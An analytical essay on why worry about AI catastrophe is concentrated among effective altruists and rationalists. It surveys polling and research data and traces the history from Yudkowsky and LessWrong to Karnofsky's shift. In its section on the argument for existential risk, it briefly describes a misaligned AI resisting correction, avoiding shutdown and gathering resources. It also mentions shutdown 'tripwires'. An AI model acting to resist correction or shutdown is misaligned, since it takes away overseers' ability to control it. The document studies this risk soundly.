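# Why fear of AI catastrophe is concentrated among effective altruists and rationalists

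## Who are the effective altruists, the rationalists and the "AI doomers"?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with their money and time. The rationalist community is a network of people around the internet forum LessWrong who want to reason better (it has nothing to do with the rationalism of Descartes). One of the chief concerns of both groups is that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it, and this concern is far more common among them than in most other groups.

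GiveWell, a charity evaluator best known for recommending mosquito nets, sets out in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* what a philanthropist could fund to make AI systems safer. Outsiders find this combination of causes strange. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'*, published in September 2026, calls the popular versions of these ideas absurd and says it gives pause that so many of the people warning about AI hold them, but adds that this does not show AI to be safe. A companion piece, *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, reports that the same groups are also widespread among the people building AI.

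### Two movements with loose edges

EA starts from a moral argument that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer made in 1972. Singer argued that if we should ruin our clothes to save a drowning child, we should also give up comforts to save lives in foreign countries, because distance makes no moral difference. Effective altruists also ask which way of spending the money does the most good, a question GiveWell researches for donors. According to the movement's introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, treated bednets can save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, while governments in countries like the US and UK typically spend over $1 million to save a life. Giving What We Can, which the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched in 2009, encourages people to give away at least 10% of their income. Other effective altruists choose their careers by the same reasoning,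 often with advice from the organisation 80,000 Hours.

When they compare causes, people in EA look for problems that are large, tractable and neglected. Neglected problems are often ones that most people find remote or exaggerated, and the organisers admit in *Effective altruism in depth* that the movement often ends up with such causes. Their example is AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems further human values even when they match or surpass people in ability. By their count, a few thousand researchers work on alignment, while hundreds of thousands or more work on making AI more powerful.

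AI is still only one of several EA causes. Richard Chappell, a philosopher and EA proponent quoted in The Standard, names three big ones: global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, concedes in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis. But he says it is false that EA is AI safety, and that global health and development has received much more money for many years.

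The rationalists' stated aim is more general. The LessWrong team write on the forum's welcome page that members seek to hold true beliefs and to reach their goals effectively. Rationalists are fond of Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for how much new evidence should change a belief, and they send newcomers to the Sequences, a long set of essays by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

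The rationalist community was interested in AI from the start. Yudkowsky had already co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and by MIRI's own account the posts that gave rise to LessWrong were part of his effort to build a field around the alignment problem. The LessWrong team give other reasons for the interest. The study of AI overlaps with the study of reasoning, and many members who wanted to improve the world as much as possible became convinced years ago that AI would matter a great deal. The team run the site mostly in the hope of making powerful AI turn out well. Yudkowsky's role as the forum's founding writer partly explains the rationalists' concern about AI, but not why so many readers who came for something else ended up agreeing with him. Sonia Joseph, for example, who was profiled in Bloomberg Businessweek's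 *The Real-Life Consequences of Silicon Valley’s AI Obsession* (2023), came to the community at 14 through his Harry Potter fan fiction and later moved to the Bay Area to work in AI research.

Nobody keeps a membership list for either movement. EA has no leader or spokesperson, and one attendee at its New York conference in October 2026 told AFP that it was a "values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says he does not belong to it. Yet he once shared a home with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, who is now married to Amodei's sister and works at Anthropic. Journalists also disagree about the boundaries. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) counts Yudkowsky among the effective altruists, while The Standard puts him at the centre of rationalism, a "neighboring movement" that overlaps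 heavily with EA. The radio station's guide also separates effective altruists from "safetyists", such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, because effective altruists fund the work and safetyists do it. That distinction is hard to maintain, because people inspired by EA also helped start alignment teams at the leading AI companies. How much the groups appear to overlap will depend on whether researchers ask people what they call themselves or look at where they work and whom they know.

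### The argument for existential risk from AI

Existential risk from AI is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The basic case for it is that AI companies are trying to build systems that can do anything a person can do, and there is no obvious reason for progress to stop there. Developers train such a system until it behaves well in the situations they test, rather than writing its goals line by line, which leaves them unsure what it will pursue in other situations. If its goals do not match ours, it will have reason to resist correction, avoid being switched off and gather resources, because each of these helps with almost any goal. If it is also more capable than people, people may be unable to take back control.

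MIRI's *The Problem* is a full statement of this case from its most pessimistic proponents. It cites AlphaGo Zero, which went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to surpassing every human player in three days, as evidence that AI need not stop at the human level. Sceptics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun reply that a machine would have no intrinsic desire to preserve itself. The MIRI researchers think it would not need one, because a system that pursues any goal with enough skill will treat being switched off as an obstacle, much as a chess program treats a threat to its king. Much of the disagreement is about whether real AI systems will pursue goals that persistently.

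### Three views under one label

"AI doomer" is a label, often hostile, for someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely or that the risk of one is far too high to accept. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The journalist Garrison Lovely writes in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* (2025) that the people given this label would more often call themselves advocates for AI safety. According to *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), a critique published in Palladium, they first used the name "AI safety", gave it up when people with smaller worries adopted it, and then lost "AI alignment" in the same way.

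Even inside the movements, "doomer" has no settled meaning. *Some reasons to not say doomer*, a forum post, reports several definitions that people gave when asked at a party. Some meant a person who put the chance of catastrophe at 80% or more, others meant anyone who thought the problem worth worrying about, even at 5%, and others meant a member of the circle around MIRI. The post suggests saying "AI pessimist" or "AI concerned" instead, or spelling out what the person believes.

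People use the label "AI doomer" for different positions. One is that AI catastrophe is likely. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI hold this view, which is reflected in the title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Another position is that catastrophe is less likely than not, but the stakes are high enough to justify heavy effort now. *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an online explainer, attributes a broad form of this view (extinction is plausible enough to justify sacrifices to prevent it) to many AI researchers and to heads of AI companies.

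The remaining position is a policy view that AI development should stop. MIRI's staff want all development halted until someone solves the alignment problem. Senator Bernie Sanders, who comes from neither movement, has called for an immediate pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than humans in all domains. People can favour a ban, or prefer research to one, whether they think catastrophe is improbable or quite probable.

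Critics often describe doomers as also believing that powerful AI will arrive soon. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, Sacks declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Lovely that the case "isn't about imminence". He thinks the danger would be the same if powerful AI arrived later.

### Credence, p(doom), expected value and longtermism

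A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow thinks there is a 70% chance of rain. People in these circles often ask one another for their p(doom), meaning their credence in AI catastrophe.

Estimates of the risk vary widely. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has said he would tell governments there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. In April 2024 he put the risk of "the existential threat" at more than 50%. 80,000 Hours once estimated about a 10% chance of a severe, even existential, catastrophe within 100 years. *Public explainer on AI as an existential risk* repeats that figure, which a reviewer of its draft already considered old.

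These numbers are answers to different questions. MIRI's is conditional on what governments do, Hinton's 10% covers 20 years, and the estimate from 80,000 Hours covers a century and seems to include disasters short of extinction. Surveys also differ in their definitions and time limits, so a gap between two groups' answers can be partly due to the wording.

Effective altruists usually reason in terms of expected value when deciding what to do under uncertainty. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose AI has a 5% chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive. The expected loss is 0.05 × 8 billion, or 400 million lives. A research programme that cut the probability to 4.9% would save 8 million lives in expectation, even though it would most likely make no difference to whether anyone died.

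The figure grows again if future people are counted. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral concern of our time, or even the chief one. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations from existing, so a longtermist counts the deaths of today's eight billion people as a small part of the total loss.

### What each explanation predicts

There are four proposed explanations for why the worry is concentrated in these groups: shared moral views, the habit of stating explicit probabilities, trust in long arguments, and recruitment, friendship and money. They can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions about who will worry and when. None of them establishes whether the worry is justified, and rejecting a claim solely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy.

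One possible explanation is shared moral views. People in these movements may see the same danger as everyone else but care more about it because they give weight to future generations. If so, effective altruists and outsiders should differ more in how high they rank the danger than in how probable they think it is. Within EA, longtermists should give AI a higher priority than people whose main concern is malaria, while stating much the same p(doom). This explanation looks weaker the higher the probability estimates are, because a person who sees a 10% chance of everyone dying within 20 years does not need unusual moral views to be alarmed.

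The habit of putting numbers on beliefs could make people more worried about AI even if their moral views are no different from anyone else's. Many people treat an improbable, unproven danger as no danger at all, but someone who has written down 5% is more likely to multiply it by the harm at stake. If this habit drives the worry, other people who have it should worry too, especially superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions. They tend to be well calibrated, meaning that events to which they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. If superforecasters give far lower probabilities of AI catastrophe than effective altruists do, the habit cannot explain why effective altruists' probabilities are high, though it might still explain why they act on them.

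Trust in long arguments is a different trait. The case for existential risk from AI depends on several premises all being true. If there are five independent premises, each 80% likely, the chance that all of them are true is only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Some people will accept a startling conclusion reached this way, while others take it as a sign that one of the steps is wrong. If this is what divides the two groups, sceptics should often accept many of the steps but reject the conclusion, and people who accept the conclusion should hold other unusual views that they reached by argument. Outsiders should also become more convinced as direct evidence about AI systems replaces some of the steps.

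The least flattering explanation is social. Joseph found that many rationalists and effective altruists in the Bay Area worked together, invested in one another's companies, shared houses and socialised mainly with each other. People in such a network may adopt a belief because others they trust hold it, without assessing the grounds themselves. *Will AI Kill You?*, by the journalist Jesse Singal, quotes and criticises the computer scientist Cal Newport, who says that anyone in rationalist circles who doubted that AI would transform the world would seem uninformed. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* accuses the most prominent alarmists of making AI panic their career and source of income.

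If social ties are the main cause of worry about AI, worry should rise with time spent in the community and with dependence on its jobs and grants, and outsiders who study the same arguments at length should mostly remain unconvinced. But a selection effect could also produce this pattern, since people who already fear AI have a reason to join and those who do not may drift away. Researchers cannot distinguish selection from persuasion with a survey taken at a single moment. They need to know whether people began to worry before or after they joined.

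## How large is the overlap?

"Overlap" can mean the share of effective altruists and rationalists who fear AI catastrophe, or the share of all people with that fear who belong to either movement. Because the movements are small, the first share can be high while the second is close to zero.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a country has 20,000 effective altruists and rationalists, 70% of whom fear AI catastrophe, and 260 million other adults, 5% of whom do. Then 14,000 members of these groups and 13 million other adults are worried. A member is 14 times as likely to be worried as another adult, but only about one worried person in 930 is a member.

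Members could still make up most of the people working on AI risk. If 2,000 members and 1,000 outsiders worked full time on reducing the risk, members would be two-thirds of that workforce. A journalist who interviewed those workers would mostly meet members, while a pollster who called random households would find that most people worried about AI are outsiders.

### Effective altruists and rationalists

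The 2024 EA Survey is the fullest source on what effective altruists think. About 1,850 people rated how much of the movement's resources each cause should get, on a five-step scale from none at all to "top priority". Roughly 70% put AI risk at or near the top, and a similar share did so for global health and poverty, since respondents could rate several causes highly. About 35% called AI risk a top priority, compared with 30% for global health and poverty and 21% for animal welfare.

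The tie between AI risk and global health and poverty is fairly new. Global health and poverty clearly ranked first in 2015, and AI risk has risen steadily since the organisers first included it. When asked to divide the movement's resources, respondents on average gave about 37% to helping people in the near term, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to animals.

These answers are about priorities, so they are not estimates of p(doom). Someone with a high p(doom) may still give AI a low rating because they doubt money can help.

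Priorities vary with how involved people are. Respondents who called themselves highly engaged in EA would give 38.9% of resources to longtermist causes (a category that included global catastrophic risks), compared with 29.7% among less engaged respondents. The highly engaged would give 29.6% to near-term causes that help people, and the less engaged 45.8%. Engagement predicted these preferences better than age, sex or the year in which a respondent got involved. Once the analysts controlled for engagement, the year of joining made little difference, so concern about AI does not seem to grow just with years of membership. People who already favor longtermist causes may become more engaged, or engagement may persuade people to favor them.

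A smaller survey from the same year, reported in AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, seems to contradict this one. The roughly 250 effective altruists surveyed rated global health and development, animal welfare, and research on effective giving as more promising than AI risk. Only about a quarter agreed that longtermist causes should be effective altruism's main focus, and about the same proportion thought the movement's shift towards longtermism had been good.

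Part of the difference may come from the wording of the questions. AE Studio's word, "promising", suggests that effort will pay off, so someone who thinks AI is very dangerous but hard to make safe might rate it lower on this scale than on the EA Survey's. AE Studio also sent technical alignment researchers to a separate survey, which removed many of the people most likely to favour AI work. It recruited its much smaller sample through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum that offered a $40 donation to charity for each eligible response. I would put more weight on the EA Survey for the ranking of causes, but the two results are fairly close on AI itself, since most of AE Studio's respondents called AI risk at least "somewhat promising".

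The same respondents expected other effective altruists to rate AI and other existential risks at 4.43 out of 5 on average, but the actual mean was 3.84. AE Studio noticed that these guesses matched the distribution of funding better than the actual ratings did, and suggested that members mistake the big funders' preferences for the community's. Outsiders who know the movement mainly through its best-funded projects probably overestimate how much its members prioritise AI risk too.

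There is less data on the rationalists. In LessWrong's 2023 census, 28% of those who answered a question about EA considered themselves members, another 35% answered "sorta", and 37% said no. The two movements therefore share many people, though far from all. About 16% worked or studied in AI. Harry Potter fan fiction had led 28% to the community, and EA websites only 4%.

The census is a poor measure of fear, however. Its probability questions included one about global catastrophic risk in general but none about AI catastrophe. The median respondent expected AI to be able to do the intellectual tasks of human experts in 2030, but expecting powerful AI soon is different from expecting it to kill everyone.

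Only 558 people took the census, down from 3,083 in 2016, and three-quarters of them found it through LessWrong. Even so, 60% had never been to a LessWrong meetup, and 73% said they did not meet other members in person in their everyday lives. Living in shared houses and going to parties together, as some members do in the Bay Area, is not typical of the forum's readers.

### AI researchers

AI researchers who fear AI catastrophe are an obvious group to count, because many of them know the technology well and came to it for other reasons. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. It published the fourth edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024.

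In the survey's main question, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely they thought it was that progress in AI would either wipe out humanity or leave it severely disempowered for good. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

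The median doubled in a year, from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next.

The averages also hide wide disagreement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares chatbots' answers with those of the 1,321 researchers who were asked the same question in 2023. It reports that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. A typical researcher's estimate is far below MIRI's "upward of 90%", but about half of the researchers gave a probability that most people would find alarming for any other technology.

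Researchers also expect AI to surpass people sooner than they used to. In 2016 they gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. In the 2024 survey that date was 2042. The LessWrong median was earlier still, at 2030, but that question covered only intellectual tasks.

### Objections to the researcher surveys

The first worry about these figures is that the people who answered may not be representative. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for the latest edition and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, of which it kept 1,580. If researchers who fear AI are more likely to answer a survey about its dangers, the results will exaggerate the fear.

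Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people attending a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. Some of that gap may come from slightly different wording, the answer format, or the two years of AI progress between the surveys. But people who choose to attend an event on existential risk clearly differ from people selected for having published a conference paper.

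AI Impacts checked its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers for this kind of bias. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed paper on the survey, reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes a badly skewed sample less likely, but the more worried people within each group may still have been more likely to respond.

In the 2024 edition of the survey, 51% of the 1,489 researchers who answered the extinction questions, or about 760 people, put the risk at 10% or more. That count would be the same even if every researcher who ignored the invitation thought the risk was below 10%, and it includes only people who published at six venues in a single year. Some of the 760 may be effective altruists or rationalists. The survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at those venues, and these data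 don't show whether their absence raises or lowers the median.

Another objection is that the main question combines extinction with disempowerment and sets no time limit, so it is wrong to report the answer as the chance that AI will kill everyone. AI Impacts replies in the *FAQ* on its methods that it asked about such outcomes in four ways in 2023. Three versions produced a median of 5% and one produced 10%. The result therefore does not depend on one phrasing, although people who answer 5% when asked about any unlikely disaster would produce the same pattern.

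The survey itself contains better evidence that researchers' estimates are rough. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave even odds that machines would beat people at every task by 2042, but the date for even odds was 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap. If a change of wording can shift forecasts this much for a technology that respondents work on every day, their estimates of an unprecedented catastrophe deserve at least as much caution.

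Critics also object that effective altruist donors have funded AI Impacts. Funders don't write the respondents' answers, and AI Impacts has released a reanalysis of the 2023 survey with its code, so others can check the arithmetic. The funding could still influence which questions the organisation asks, and researchers who recognise its name may be more likely to reply if they share its concerns. It would be a good test for a different organisation to repeat the survey.

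The publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The sample is too small to support firm conclusions, and "major risk" is vaguer than extinction, but the mixture of hope and serious worry resembles what AI Impacts found.

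### Safety researchers

Alignment researchers seem to agree mainly that alignment research is going badly. In AE Studio's other survey, of about 125 of them, most did not think that current research was on track to solve the alignment problem before AI reaches human level, or that it covered enough of the plausible approaches.

They were more divided about what to do. Roughly two-thirds seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development, which covers everything from the complete halt MIRI demands to a modest delay. But they generally rejected the idea that safety research is incompatible with work on more powerful AI. They were keenest on testing models for dangerous abilities and studying their inner workings, and much less keen on theoretical work.

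Most respondents also did not expect human-level AI within five years, though they thought their colleagues did. They overestimated how extreme the community's opinion was, as the effective altruists did with AI risk.

Alignment researchers also differ from other effective altruists in their politics and values. About 55% described themselves as politically progressive, compared with 80% of the effective altruists, and they placed less value on compassion and more on liberty. Most of the alignment researchers were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more. Opinions can change quickly in a field with so many newcomers, so these answers from 2024 may already be out of date.

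This survey cannot show how many safety researchers come from outside the two movements. AE Studio recruited nearly all of its respondents on LessWrong and the EA Forum, so a safety researcher who reads neither was unlikely to hear about it. The sample included people at OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and several universities, but people who work at these places can also belong to either movement.

### The public

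Polls indicate that far more Americans worry about AI catastrophe than belong to the two movements. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That is close to the proportion of effective altruists who give AI risk a high priority, but a person can be "somewhat concerned" about a risk without making it a priority.

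Questions about likelihood get lower figures. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, summarised in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Taken literally, the Politico result means that 17% of Americans are about as pessimistic as MIRI, though probably few of them have thought about it as long or would bet on it.

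Whether public concern has risen or fallen depends on the period. In 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, though at least four other possible causes of extinction each worried more people. MarketingProfs reported that the figure had dropped to 36% by late 2024, and YouGov (2025) then recorded a rise. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that the increase since 2023 has been among liberals, from 42% to 61%, while conservatives have stayed at about 45%. Much of the recent polling followed weeks of news about rogue AI agents and warnings from people inside the AI companies.

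Familiarity with the technology does not clearly reduce the worry. In the late 2024 poll, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. In a later YouGov poll about technology in general, people who had worked in the industry were about as concerned that technology would end the human race (43%) as the public was (41%). Respondents in both polls assessed their own knowledge or experience, so neither result shows how careful study of the arguments would affect concern.

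The public and safety researchers do not always have the same danger in mind. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. Still, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults think it is very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

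If the 27% in Jain's poll held for all 260 million adults in the earlier example, about 70 million people would think extinction from AI likely. Even if all 20,000 imagined members agreed, they would be fewer than one in 3,000 of those people. The belief is therefore not confined to effective altruists and rationalists, though they may have helped spread it.

They differ much more from the public in how high they rank the problem. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. Among effective altruists, 35% called AI risk a top priority. The questions differ, because a voter could name only two issues and an EA respondent could give any number of causes the top rating. But a gap this wide suggests that an explanation of the overlap has to include why these groups act on the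 fear as well as why they have it.

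## How did the two movements come to share the worry?

The history mostly suggests that the fear of AI spread from the rationalists and their forerunners to people who were trying to give well to charity. If so, the two groups' agreement is much weaker evidence for the argument than it would be if they had come to fear AI separately, because many people may be repeating a single judgement. The fear spread slowly, however. Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of GiveWell whose change of mind led to the first large grants, heard the case in 2007 and did not accept it until early 2015.

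### Warnings before either movement

The British mathematician Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon surpass people, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), gave a similar warning in 1960. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) quotes Wiener's fear that "the dominance of the machine" would come nearer as machines grew more efficient, and traces today's concern with existential risk from AI to cybernetics.

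I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, added the idea of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

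People can reach this worry without belonging to either movement or anything like one, as Turing, Wiener and Good did, but those three did not build organisations around it.

### From hastening superintelligence to fearing it

Organised concern about AI catastrophe grew out of transhumanism, whose followers want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. In the 1990s many transhumanists, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, talked on the Extropians' mailing list. At that time Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence to be built as soon as possible. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he was 17 when he wrote the first version of "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996. (The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI begins to redesign itself and quickly surpasses human intelligence.) Two years later he published a first design for a "transhuman AI".

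Yudkowsky reasoned that if there were moral truths, a superintelligence would discover them and act on them. If there were none, building it could do no harm, because nothing would matter. In July 2000 he and Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur he knew from the Extropians' list, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which is now MIRI. Its staff hoped to build the AI themselves. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, the philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of both movements, points out that a mailing list Yudkowsky started in 2001 was still advertising "strategies to accelerate the Singularity".

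By then Yudkowsky had accepted that designers ought to make an AI "Friendly", meaning that its goals should be good for people, but only as a precaution. *My Naturalistic Awakening* describes how his view changed while he was writing a science-fiction story about a device that forced a chosen outcome to happen, though it did not think and had not evolved. He saw that the device, human intelligence and natural selection all narrow the range of possible futures, and he called each of them an optimisation process. Such a process does not need wisdom or desires, and its designer could give it any goal, so he no longer had a reason to expect a superintelligence to find the right values by itself. He concluded that his 1997 design would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run, and killed everyone for nothing.

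Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) dates this realisation to late 2002 and ends by saying that his training as a rationalist began then. If that is right, even the founder's fear came before his rationalism. But both essays recall events from about six years earlier, and he admits he is unsure of their order. One reader who remembered the period thought most of them had happened a year earlier than he said.

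### LessWrong began with the worry

Yudkowsky began writing for a general audience in November 2006, when he and the economist Robin Hanson became the main writers of the blog Overcoming Bias. He founded LessWrong in March 2009 and used his posts from the blog as its first content, according to the EA Forum's entry on the site. He wanted readers to reason better, both for its own sake and to build a field around the alignment problem.

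The rationalists' agreement with Yudkowsky about AI is weak independent evidence that he is right. He held his view before the community existed, and he wrote the essays from which most early members learned what good reasoning was. People who found those essays convincing were more likely to stay, and probably also more likely to find him convincing about AI.

Still, the founder's purpose does not show that his readers took the belief on trust. Hanson, who shared a blog with him, argued at length against his forecast of a sudden leap to superintelligence. Karnofsky published the most thorough early critique of the Singularity Institute only on LessWrong, because he believed everyone interested would see it there. Many commenters praised it.

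### How the worry reached the charity world

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007 to find charities that could prove their results. That year they met several people who told them about Yudkowsky's ideas, including Carl Shulman and Michael Vassar, later president of the Singularity Institute. These people argued that reducing existential risk was the most promising way to do good and that AI was an especially important part of it. Karnofsky recounts this in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which he wrote in 2016 as head of Open Philanthropy, the grantmaking organisation that grew out of GiveWell.

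Karnofsky calls these people "pre-effective-altruists". The term "effective altruism" did not become prominent until 2013, and in 2007 it was not clear to him that altruism was central to the group. The writing he associated with them was mostly about rationality. His account is good evidence that he got the idea from them, because it is firsthand and he had little to gain in 2016 from admitting that it came from people he had once thought unimpressive.

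EA's other starting point was Oxford, where MacAskill and Ord launched Giving What We Can in 2009. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had run the university's Future of Humanity Institute since 2005, and Ord also worked there, so the Oxford givers had colleagues who studied human extinction. But Bostrom had taken part in the same transhumanist discussions as Yudkowsky in the 1990s, so the Oxford group did not come to the worry independently. Vassar and Shulman later recommended Bostrom's essay "Astronomical Waste" to Karnofsky as the case for giving priority to existential risk.

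Ideas about charity also spread in the other direction, to LessWrong. Karnofsky believes that members rarely discussed effective giving there until mid-2010, when one of them posted an article in favour of it. Later that year the site held a contest for the best article on efficient charity. Longterm Wiki's *LessWrong* reports that about 31% of respondents to the 2014 EA survey had come to EA through the forum. The wiki is largely machine-written, so this figure needs checking. If it is roughly right, a large minority of early effective altruists had already been reading a site whose founder considered AI the most important problem in the world.

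### Karnofsky's early doubts

In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. But he doubted that donating to the Singularity Institute would help.

One reader asked how any ordinary charity could compete with even a small reduction in the risk of extinction. Karnofsky replied that people jumped too quickly from the size of the stakes to the conclusion that they should fund existential risk charities. He was bothered that the arguments would have sounded equally good whatever the facts about the world, the proposals or the people involved. He compared them to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger offers no evidence but promises a benefit so large that even a tiny chance of receiving it seems to justify handing over your wallet.

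Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, challenged him on this in the comments. A voter in a swing state has perhaps a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a US presidential election, and nobody thinks such a voter is being mugged. By the same reasoning, Beckstead said, it would not be foolish to pay for a 1 in 10 million chance of cutting existential risk by one percentage point. That is an expected reduction of one in a billion, which he thought a lifetime of effective donations could plausibly achieve.

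In 2010 there were about seven billion people, so reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion would have saved about seven lives in expectation. At the current estimate of $5,500 per life, treated bednets would save as many for $38,500. Many people who give a tenth of their income donate more than that over a lifetime. Beckstead's threshold may answer the charge that the donor has fallen for Pascal's mugging, but it does not make AI a better cause than malaria unless the donor also counts future generations or can reduce the risk by much more. Beckstead allowed that other uses of the money might do more good.

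Karnofsky answered that he did not object to acting on small probabilities. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the estimate, but in this case he had no idea what the probability was.

### The 2012 critique

Karnofsky spent more time on the question in 2011, when he interviewed the institute's staff and debated its merits with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety. The staff told him that Vassar was working on a panel of experts to make sense of research on topics such as diet and nutrition (Karnofsky, 2011). In the published exchange with Karnofsky (GiveWell, 2011), Tallinn hoped for tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it began to behave unexpectedly. Karnofsky thought some of the institute's work was like designing Facebook before anyone used the internet.

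In 2012 Karnofsky set out his objections in full on LessWrong. One was that even an AI built to be Friendly would be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90% even if the institute proved its design safe and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check the proof. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. The proof might contain an error, or the formal definition of "safe" might leave something out.

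Karnofsky also objected that the institute had overlooked the difference between tools and agents. A tool such as Google Maps works out the best route and leaves the driver to decide what to do, whereas an agent would carry out the action it judged best. He argued that nearly all software ran as a tool, that advanced AI probably could too, and that a tool would have no reason to deceive its users. He considered the reply that competing teams would build agents to get ahead of one another, but thought programmers that reckless would not stop to use the institute's safety theory either. Readers replied in the comments that people who follow a complicated plan without understanding it give the planner a good deal of power, and that programmers routinely let reliable tools act without asking.

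He also thought the institute's scenario was far more specific than it looked, because it required a sudden jump from ordinary software to an AI vastly more intelligent than people. If specialised programs improved gradually instead, they might change the world so much that existing safety theory became useless. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would prove irrelevant, unimportant or close to meaningless.

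The rest of the critique was about the organisation. He saw few impressive endorsements or achievements, little effort to test its abilities, and an unsupported belief that its staff and supporters were unusually rational. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of its $541,080 budget. He advised donors not to give, but called reducing global catastrophic risks a fairly promising cause that GiveWell would investigate. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or not yet answered clearly in writing.

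These objections were mostly about the remedy, so Karnofsky did not have to change his mind about everything to end up worried. He was already more pessimistic than the institute about whether anyone could make a superintelligent agent safe, a view close to MIRI's today.

### What changed his mind

Karnofsky's technical objections rested on an assumption that if the danger were real, experts in the relevant field would say so. Few did, so he supposed that they had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to make, and that the difference between tools and agents was probably one of them.

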